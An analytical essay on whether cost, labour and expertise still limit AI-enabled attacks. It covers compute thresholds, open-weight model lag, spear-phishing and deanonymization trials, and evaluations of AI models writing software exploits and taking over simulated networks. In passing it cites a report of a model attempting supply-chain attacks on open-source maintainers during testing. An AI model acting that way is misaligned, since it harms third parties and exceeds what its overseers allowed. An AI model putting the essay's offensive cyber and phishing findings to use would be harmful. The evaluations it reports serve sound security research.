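A reasonable central guess is that training costs and usage costs both fall tenfold per year, but an argument that depends on the exact rate is weak. Anyone who claims that a capability will stay too expensive for five years should check whether the claim would still hold if costs fell several times faster.

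### Downloading a model instead of training one

The third assumption in Pilz and colleagues' model, that developers use only the AI models they train themselves, is false today. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of a training run without paying for it. The small group in the invented example waited six years for X, but it could get X the same day if someone released an open-weight model that had it.

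The delay then depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the overall gap at about three months on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grew by a day every day after that. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

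In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. A closed model from March scored 157, and one from April scored 162.

Raschka's gap of three months and Epoch AI's of six or seven differ partly because Epoch AI's figure is for cybersecurity. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, two to three months less than in cybersecurity. Timing also matters, because Raschka's figure depends on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out after Epoch AI published its cybersecurity figure. Raschka also used scores from a different company, Artificial Analysis, and some of the scores on Epoch AI's cybersecurity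 index come from only a few tests.

Even within cybersecurity, the gap between open and closed models depends on the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. On 70 short tests of specific skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because the study used fewer simulations than short tasks. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

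Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar problems.

None of these estimates exceeds a year. If companies keep publishing weights, the cost of training protects the public from a capability for only months after the leading laboratories have it. Publication depends on a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, which could stop. Training costs would then protect the public from new capabilities for longer, but models already published would stay in circulation. Each release also raises the baseline against which evaluators measure the marginal risk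 of the next model.

Running a downloaded model can be cheap. In the AISI study, one long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

### Thresholds counted in training operations

Some laws use the size of a training run as a sign of how dangerous a model might be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, including testing them and reporting serious incidents. The threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate how many operations a training run will take before it begins.

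As algorithms improve, a model can reach the same capability with fewer training operations and fall below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about twice the threshold. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24, a little over half the threshold, yet it scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. GPT-5, released less than six months before Kimi K2.5, scored only slightly more, at 150. It may have taken 11 times as many operations to train as Kimi K2.5, although Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

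Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. Reasoning models work this way, and a threshold on training operations does not count that computation. In AISI's simulated attack, models generally completed more steps as they generated more text, though GLM-5.2 stalled after 11 of the 32 steps. Barnett notes that if dangerous results require a lot of computation during use, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and governments could monitor those clusters. The low cost of the AISI runs suggests that a long attack attempt does not always need a large cluster.

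Small models are a further difficulty. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) analysed more than 5,000 open-weight language models and found that the model size needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases, and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer-grade hardware. The simulations measured only the computing load and assumed that small models are good enough for the job, which Puri acknowledges is not fully proven.

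Lowering the limits enough to catch such campaigns would stop many legitimate businesses and researchers first. Puri measured ordinary uses of AI, such as transcribing customer calls, predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems, and found that all of them took more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns.

Supporters of compute thresholds can answer that the thresholds are meant to give governments early warning. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest training runs usually produce new capabilities first, so a government that monitors those runs can learn of a danger before it spreads. It can use the interval to prepare, as the policy researcher Helen Toner recommends. The AI Act also lets the European Commission change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

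This is a good defence of thresholds as an early warning, with two qualifications. First, some specialised models need very little computing power to train, so they could be dangerous without coming near the threshold. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as many operations as training GPT-3. Second, the warning may come only months before an open-weight model with the same capability appears.

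The power to revise a compute threshold helps less if the goal is to limit how many people have a dangerous capability. Regulators would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow if they wanted to single out the newest and largest models, but they would have to lower it every year as algorithms improve if they wanted to contain a capability that already exists. Even then, the threshold would not affect anyone who had already downloaded the weights.

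## Time and labour: attacks that were too slow to repeat

Some attacks have never needed much data, computing power or skill, but they take time to repeat. Most people who can write an email could spend an hour reading about a stranger online and then send that stranger a convincing lie. Doing the same to 10,000 strangers would take 10,000 hours, so hardly anyone does. This limit mainly protects people whom no attacker has a special reason to choose. It does little for a person with a determined enemy, who will be willing to spend the hour.

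### When an attack is worth the trouble

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, G the attacker's gain from a success, and C the cost of an attempt, including the attacker's time. The attack pays when

p × G > C.

Dividing by p gives the smallest gain worth pursuing, C / p.

In a hypothetical example, a fraudster can reach a million people. Of these, 1,000 have $10,000 each to steal, 99,000 have $500 each and 900,000 have $50 each. One attempt in 100 succeeds. An attempt costs $20 at first, mostly in labour, and then software makes it cheaper.

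| Cost per target | Smallest gain worth pursuing | People worth attacking | Expected victims | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,000 | 1,000 | 10 | $100,000 |
| $1 | $100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | $595,000 |
| $0.10 | $10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $1,045,000 |

When the cost per attempt falls 200-fold, the number of victims rises 1,000-fold, because far more people have a little money than a lot. The software doesn't have to be as persuasive as the fraudster. If its ten-cent attempts worked only half as often, the smallest gain worth pursuing would be $20, and everyone would still be worth attacking.

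### Practical obscurity

American law calls this kind of protection "practical obscurity". In the U.S. Supreme Court case *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a television journalist and a press-freedom group wanted the FBI's rap sheet on Charles Medico, whose family's company a state commission had linked to organised crime. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and sentences. They argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose because these events were already on public record somewhere.

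The government replied that rap sheets had a "practical obscurity" worth preserving, and the Court agreed. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". Because the individual facts were public, Medico's privacy depended on the work needed to collect them.

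The same idea came up in *US v. Jones* (2012), with the police in the role of the attacker. Officers attached a GPS tracker to the Jeep Antoine Jones drove and followed it for four weeks. As Thompson (2012) explains in *United States v. Jones*, a report for Congress, all nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment but disagreed about why. The majority relied on the physical act of attaching the device.

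Justice Alito, writing for four justices, wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, which only an unusually important case could justify. Justice Sotomayor, who joined the majority, added that cheap, secret tracking avoids two ordinary checks on the police, "limited police resources and community hostility".

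Alito left open whether long-term tracking would also intrude on privacy in investigations of extraordinary crimes, where the police might have paid for it anyway. In the condition above, these are the cases where G already exceeded the old C.

### Personalised phishing

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or reveal a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry figure that spear phishing makes up only 0.1 percent of phishing emails but is linked to 66 percent of data breaches. Attackers would presumably use such an effective method more often if it took less work.

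*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains how labour limits fraud. Only some people will ever pay a fraudster, who cannot know in advance who they are and so wastes time on the others. If 1 percent of people are viable targets, attacking everybody is profitable only if the net gain from a success is more than 99 times the loss from a failure.

A fraudster can make more money by ranking people and attacking only the most promising. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times what a failure costs. When 10 percent of people are viable targets, the fraudster profits most by attacking 82 percent of those targets. When 1 percent are viable, the best share to attack falls to 34 percent. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims almost 24-fold. Herley concluded that when viable targets are rare enough, many attacks "pose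 no economic threat".

This is a bottleneck argument that depends on the cost of an attempt. In Herley's model, a tenfold fall in cost roughly cancels a tenfold fall in the share of viable targets. If attempts in the second case became ten times cheaper, the fraudster would again attack about 80 percent of viable targets.

Herley also explained why scammers say they are from Nigeria. Sending the first email takes almost no work, and the labour begins when somebody replies. A ridiculous story about Nigerian millions puts off sceptics who would waste the fraudster's time. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed, and that beginners may be copying a familiar format. This is a fair criticism of his explanation, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

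The cost of handling replies can preserve some of the old protection. Suppose that in the invented example 5 percent of people reply to the ten-cent message, and each reply takes $20 of labour to handle. The average cost per target is then $1.10, so the smallest gain worth pursuing is $110, and the 900,000 people with $50 are safe again. They lose that protection if software can also handle the replies.

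#### Trials with real recipients

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes Lohn and Jackson's 2022 model of AI's effect on cyber threats, in which AI matched human experts at phishing, with a click rate of 30 percent, only under optimistic assumptions. Early trials seemed to support this caution. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary of *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), which tested 112 people, emails written by GPT-4 had click rates of up to 44 percent, while emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached 79 percent.

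A year later the gap seemed to have closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people into four groups. An ordinary phishing email got clicks from 12 percent of its group. Emails written by human experts got clicks from 54 percent, as did emails that AI researched and wrote on its own. AI emails with some human help got clicks from 56 percent. A journal published the trial in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*.

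With about 25 people per group, each of the higher percentages has a margin of error of nearly 20 points. The human experts also had a harder task, because they wrote one email for their whole group, about a research project that would suit students and academics, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The trial shows that automated tailoring can do about as well as a good message aimed at a small group, but it didn't compare AI with an expert who studies each target.

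In the largest trial of personalised AI phishing so far, Czybik and colleagues sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. A researcher with expertise in phishing wrote individual emails to 100 people, with seven minutes for each, and 24 percent of the recipients clicked. Of the 3,310 people who received individual emails written by AI, 10 percent clicked. About 4 percent clicked on generic emails, whether a person or AI had written them.

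The human expert therefore did more than twice as well as the AI. But the AI emails cost about three cents each, while the 100 human emails took nearly 12 hours. At $30 an hour, each human email cost $3.50 and each click about $14.50. Each click on an AI email cost about 30 cents, nearly 50 times less. As in the invented example, the worse attack is so much cheaper that it is profitable against many more people.

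The study's claim that personalisation almost tripled the click rate probably overstates the effect. Only employees with information about them online could receive personalised emails, while most of those who got generic emails had no such information. As a check, some employees with online information also got generic emails, and between 3.3 and 7.6 percent of them clicked, depending on the subgroup and the email. These subgroups had only about 100 people each, but their click rates suggest that personalisation had a smaller effect among comparable people.

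Employees with the most information online clicked on the AI's emails about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that when the AI had more material, its emails drifted away from the specific facts about the person. The team used small open-weight models on its own hardware, so this weakness may not last. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets.

The university had warned its staff before the trial that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced clicks. The team had also arranged for the spam filter to let the emails through, which could have increased clicks, although the university's filters flagged only one of 3,949 emails in the team's tests. Filters built on language models may do better. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, one model caught 97 percent of 363 phishing emails without a false alarm, but the set included only 18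 legitimate emails.

The click rates of 54 and 10 percent come from such different settings that the gap between them is weak evidence about progress in AI. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers expected targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers where they worked or studied, while the university staff expected an attack and had told the researchers nothing. Comparisons within each trial are more useful. In both trials, tailored AI emails drew more clicks than ordinary phishing, at a very low cost per message.

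### Identifying people behind pseudonyms

Many people write online under a pseudonym and reveal details about their job, town or hobbies over the years. A patient investigator could often identify them from these details, but for most people the work took too long to be worth doing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) calls this protection "practical obscurity", the Supreme Court's phrase, and concludes that it "no longer holds" for pseudonymous users.

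The team tested an AI agent with web access on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. For ethical reasons, the team chose people who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles, rather than trying to unmask anonymous users, and removed the names and links. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent, named the wrong person in 25 cases, and gave no answer in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

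In a larger test, the system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 professional profiles. When it was set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, it found 45 percent of them. An older statistical technique, adapted from a well-known study of Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent.

Lermen and colleagues attribute the change to cost. They do not think the AI noticed anything a skilled investigator would miss. At their prices, checking 1,000 accounts with the AI would cost between $1,000 and $4,000. An investigator who charged $50 an hour and spent three hours on each account would cost $150,000 for the same job.

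The 67 percent figure comes from people who had linked their forum accounts to their professional profiles. They were not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that such accounts are much easier to identify than most, so the figure does not apply to pseudonymous users in general. The system matched far fewer people when they had revealed less. In a test on film discussions, it had to match each person's comments in one Reddit community to the same person's comments in others. At a setting where 90 percent of its answers were right, it matched 3 percent of people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

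The closest thing to a test on people whose names were really hidden used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent identified 9 of the 33 scientists the team tried and got two wrong, although the team had to judge the matches itself and could not fully verify them. Another researcher, Li, had identified 6 of 24 in an earlier attempt. But Lermen and colleagues also cite work by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

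Mistakes matter more here than in phishing. A phishing email that fails costs the attacker three cents and usually harms nobody. But if someone runs such a system on thousands of accounts and 90 percent of its answers are right, one in ten of the people it names is the wrong person, and someone who wants to harass whoever wrote a post may not check that the name is right.

### From trials to real attackers

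Researchers can measure clicks and correct identifications, but neither is a completed harm. After a click, an attacker still has to get a password or money, and the university trial stopped at the click. Some studies stop earlier. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people who knew that the messages were simulated said whether they would open the link. These responses help researchers compare messages, but they can't be used as the p in the condition for a profitable attack.

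The samples also come from a narrow part of society. Both phishing trials took place around universities, where staff pages and publications give an AI plenty of information about its targets and unexpected invitations from strangers are normal. The identification tests relied on people who write a great deal online. A retired builder with no public profile may be much harder to phish or identify.

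There is even less evidence on how often criminals do any of this. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Engineered Persuasion*, but that total does not show how many were personalised or who wrote them. If cheap labour is changing what criminals do, the clearest sign should be tailored fraud against people with little to steal, because the old cost per target protected them. Detecting that change would require a count that records how personal each message was and how much the victim stood to lose.

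## Exploit writing: specialist skill in software

Writing a phishing email takes time but little skill, while breaking into a well-maintained computer system has usually taken both time and expert skill. The attacker needs an exploit, which is a program or input that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised control. Few people can write exploits for modern software, and security agencies and AI companies have relied on that shortage. In 2026 AI models began to do the work of these experts.

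### Finding a flaw and using it

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills, finding flaws and developing exploits, and points out that an attacker needs both.

Automated tools have helped people find software flaws for years by feeding programs millions of random inputs and recording the crashes. But a crash usually gives an attacker only a broken program. To gain control, the attacker has to make the program fail in one exact way, on a machine with several layers of defences. A single flaw may allow only one small forbidden action, so an exploit often has to combine several flaws.

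*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the two skills can be. Anthropic, the authors' employer, runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and grades the worst crash at each on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control. Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, caused at least 250 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at the third and none above that.

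This gap favoured defenders, because a programmer can fix a flaw without writing an exploit for it, while an attacker can do little with a flaw until an exploit exists. A tool that finds flaws but cannot exploit them therefore helps defenders more. In March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them".

The shortage of experts also limited which systems were worth attacking, much as the cost of labour limits fraud. A criminal might pay a specialist $12,000 for an exploit to get into a bank, but not to get into a dentist's office. This protection was incomplete, because an exploit for popular software works on every machine that still has the flaw, and the dentist might run the same software as the bank.

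### What Britain's cyber agency expected

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the next two years. The NCSC thought it highly likely that only attackers with good training data, significant expertise and resources would manage the more sophisticated uses of AI in cyberattacks. It judged that more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". It expected exploit writing to keep depending on human experts in the near term, so AI would mainly help attackers who were already capable.

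The NCSC stated some of the assumptions that bottleneck arguments often leave out. It assumed no breakthrough in "transformative AI" and advised keeping that assumption under review. It saw a "realistic possibility" that expertise and resources would matter less as better models spread. It was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay.

The forecast about 2025 appears to have been right, though it covered only 11 months. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025.

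In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* set out a new group of judgements:

- In the near term, "only highly capable state actors" with enough investment, data and expertise would use AI's full potential in advanced operations.
- Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027", and skilled people would have to stay involved.
- AI would almost certainly lead to more attacks on systems that lacked the latest security fixes.

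The NCSC also warned, reasonably, that "technical surprise is likely", but it did not say which of its judgements a surprise would overturn.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Eleven months later, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it gave only to selected partners. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. The model also took only hours to write some exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

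The story about the engineers is an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many people tried this or how many of them got no exploit, and employees of an AI company are not typical novices. But the story is directly relevant to the bottleneck, because these engineers lacked the scarce skill and still got an exploit.

Anthropic also repeated an earlier experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced them 181 times and got partway in 29 more cases. Both models worked on a test copy of one part of the browser, without the "sandbox" that normally separates a web page from the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not be enough on their own to take over someone's machine. The comparison is still informative because both models faced the same weakened target, although Carlini and colleagues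 do not say how many attempts Mythos made.

In another test, Mythos received a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them without human help. It may have relied partly on memory, because in a few cases it referred to published explanations of the exploit. Memory cannot explain its results on previously unknown flaws. On Anthropic's five-level scale, Mythos gained complete control of ten programs that had all the latest fixes.

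Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful. Outsiders could check little of what it said, because the company withheld the details of more than 99 percent of the flaws until someone fixed them. Epoch AI therefore compared Anthropic's claims with the public evidence. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

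Epoch AI found less evidence of a leap in finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million worth of free use, so the organisations may have searched harder. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, examined Mythos's findings, they confirmed one minor flaw and rejected four as false alarms, though earlier AI tools had already searched the same code. Mythos therefore seems to have advanced most clearly in exploit writing, the scarcer of the two skills.

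### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI tested Mythos as well as open-weight models. Mythos solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks, each of which tests a specific skill. AISI also uses larger simulations, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to work its way through a whole network.

The first range is the small, weakly defended company network that AISI also simulated for its tests of open-weight models. The second imitates an industrial control system. AISI tested an early version of Mythos, then a stronger one. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the stronger version was the first model to complete both ranges. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of AISI's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the progress was not confined to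 one company.

AISI warned in April that its ranges were easier than many real networks because they had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. It then built a more secure network, Zero Energy, without deliberately including an attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs.

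| Published | Model | Simulated target | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | Weakly defended company network | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | Industrial control system | None |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Weakly defended company network | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
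| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardened company network | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Hardened company network | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardened company network | 12 of 12 |

Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". Typical runs took longer than five hours but were cheap. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

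Zorz also lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but some of its standard defences were off for technical reasons, and it lacked fixes issued since September 2026. It also had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and alert staff at a real company might have stopped the models. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

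The perfect scores all come from one small network, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would succeed elsewhere. The test is also not an uplift study, because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It does show that software costing a few hundred dollars to run can compromise a hardened but unmonitored network.

Other evaluations of GPT-6 Astra had similar results. In September 2026 it became the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating, one level above the "High" rating quoted at the start. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that this means the model can, with suitable tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model exploited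 several unknown flaws in real products that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in one widely used browser component. In June, Epoch AI had named ExploitBench as one of the few benchmarks that could still distinguish the best models.

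### Defences that slow attackers and defences that stop them

Carlini and colleagues distinguish "friction", which makes an attack tedious, from "hard barriers", which are meant to make it impossible. A combination lock with 10,000 settings is friction, because anyone patient enough can open it, while a wall without a door is a hard barrier.

The difference between friction and hard barriers matters when expert labour becomes cheap. Suppose a defence adds 100 hours of specialist work to an attack. At $100 an hour, that costs the attacker $10,000, and many will give up. If software can do the same work for $50, the defence still works as designed but protects almost nobody. Extra labour doesn't help against a hard barrier, because no amount of repetition will get the attacker through. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect friction to become much weaker against attackers who use AI, and hard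 barriers to remain important.

Their tests give this some support. Mythos found several Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them remotely, because of the system's layered defences. It did write exploits that gave an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of it.

The two kinds of defence are less distinct than the terms suggest. Mythos several times used a second flaw to get past one defence that Carlini and colleagues class as a hard barrier. A hard barrier works only if no flaw elsewhere lets an attacker around it, and AI is making such flaws easier to find. Engineers who want to rely on a hard barrier therefore also have to know how likely an attacker is to find one.

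### The patch gap

When a software company learns of a flaw, it writes and publishes a fix, called a patch. Customers take time to install it because they may need to test it first, in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require downtime. The period between the disclosure of a flaw and widespread installation of the fix is called the patch gap.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because it shows them which part of the program was faulty. Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug". Turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks. Customers who installed the patch during that time were safe from the exploit.

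An invented example shows how much this delay is worth. Suppose 1,000 computers have a flaw, and their owners install the patch at a steady rate over 30 days. If attackers need 21 days to write an exploit, 300 computers are still vulnerable when it is ready, and they stay so for another 4.5 days on average. That makes 1,350 days of exposure in total. If attackers need only one day, 967 computers are vulnerable for an average of 14.5 more days, or about 14,000 days of exposure. In general, with N computers, T days to patch them all and E days to write the exploit, the total is

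N × (T − E)² / 2T,

as long as E is smaller than T. The exploit arrived 21 times sooner, and exposure rose about tenfold. To bring it back to 1,350 days, the owners would have to patch every computer in about four and a half days instead of 30.

Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* describes a follow-up study in which Anthropic tested how quickly Mythos could write such exploits. The researchers used Firefox and Windows flaws that became public in January and February 2026, after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered an answer. Mythos built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It crashed the system with 18 of 21 Windows flaws and wrote eight distinct exploits. The first preliminary exploit took 31 minutes, and the slowest of the eight took 5.7 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

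Even for Mythos, causing a crash was easier than gaining control. But an attacker does not need an exploit for every patch, and an exploit that is working within hours of a patch's release will be ready before most organisations have finished testing the patch.

#### How soon do real attacks follow?

The NCSC wrote in May 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation "has shrunk to days" and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It gave no average, sample or definition, and its figure is more than a year old and predates Mythos. Anthropic's newer figure of hours measures how long a model takes to write an exploit in a laboratory, not how soon criminals attack. The two figures together are therefore not evidence that the real delay has fallen from days to hours.

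Anyone who wants a better figure has to decide when the clock starts and stops. It could start when a researcher privately reports the flaw, when the company publishes a patch, or when a public database lists the flaw. It could stop at the first working exploit, the first known attack, or the first wave of attacks. For a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists, the time from patch to attack is negative. A few such early attacks can greatly lower an average, even if nobody is exploiting flaws any faster after a patch comes out.

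Averages also leave out the great majority of flaws, which attackers never use. Recent figures are also biased towards short delays. If an analyst counts at the end of December, a flaw disclosed on December 1 can enter the average only if somebody exploited it within 30 days. A fair comparison between years would cover the same length of time after each flaw's disclosure, and would report both the share exploited within that time and the average delay.

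### How the forecasts turned out

The NCSC's first assessment covered the two years to January 2026, which ended about ten weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, and none of the results above contradicts it within that period. Its reasoning was less accurate. The NCSC thought that good training data would remain crucial for advanced uses and that the main obstacles to automation concerned data, but Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to write exploits. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, so a broadly capable model substituted for the specialised data and expertise that attackers lacked.

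The 2025 judgement that only highly capable states would use AI's full potential in the near term is harder to check, because "near-term" has no end date. Within a year, a private company had a model that its untrained staff could use to write advanced exploits. The judgement may still be right about hostile groups, but now because Anthropic restricts who gets Mythos and OpenAI has safeguards on Astra, not because those groups lack expertise. Open-weight models are only months behind these two.

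Whether fully automated advanced attacks arrived before 2027 depends on what counts as one. AISI's December result comes close, since the models took over a hardened network without human help. But the network was simulated, the models started with a connection to it, and no staff defended it. Neither AISI nor the NCSC has described a real attack like this. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent, so one such attack would not prove the NCSC's forecast unreasonable. The NCSC expressed less doubt about its companion claim, that skilled people would have to stay involved, and AISI's test is more direct evidence against it.

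The prediction of more attacks on unpatched systems has held up best. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which made them faster, more thorough and more persistent. The NCSC stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

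In Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, this is mostly throughput uplift. The NCSC wrote that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, so the rise is not evidence that amateurs have begun to write advanced exploits. It does show that attackers adopt AI quickly once it is cheap.

Martin's article gives no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the number of flaws found was surging but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both reports could be right if attackers switched to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, or if the earlier statement relied on older data.

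In another 2026 speech, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a longer timetable. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes the agency's view that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The attacks reported in November look like an early form of this. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC responded to AISI's December results by calling them "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advising organisations to install patches within hours.

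## Laboratory skill: whether novices can do the work

An AI model can break into a computer network by itself because all the work happens on computers. Making a biological weapon also requires someone in a laboratory to handle living material and notice when something goes wrong. Many specialists therefore see a shortage of laboratory skill as the main protection against amateurs. Nobody has shown that a lack of skill no longer stops amateurs, but people misread some of the best evidence that it did.

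### Why instructions may not be enough

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea of tacit knowledge to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, wrote in 1945 that buyers and sellers act on local understanding that they often cannot put into words. Polanyi argued in 1966 that scientists rely on traditions and learned practices as well as explicit methods.

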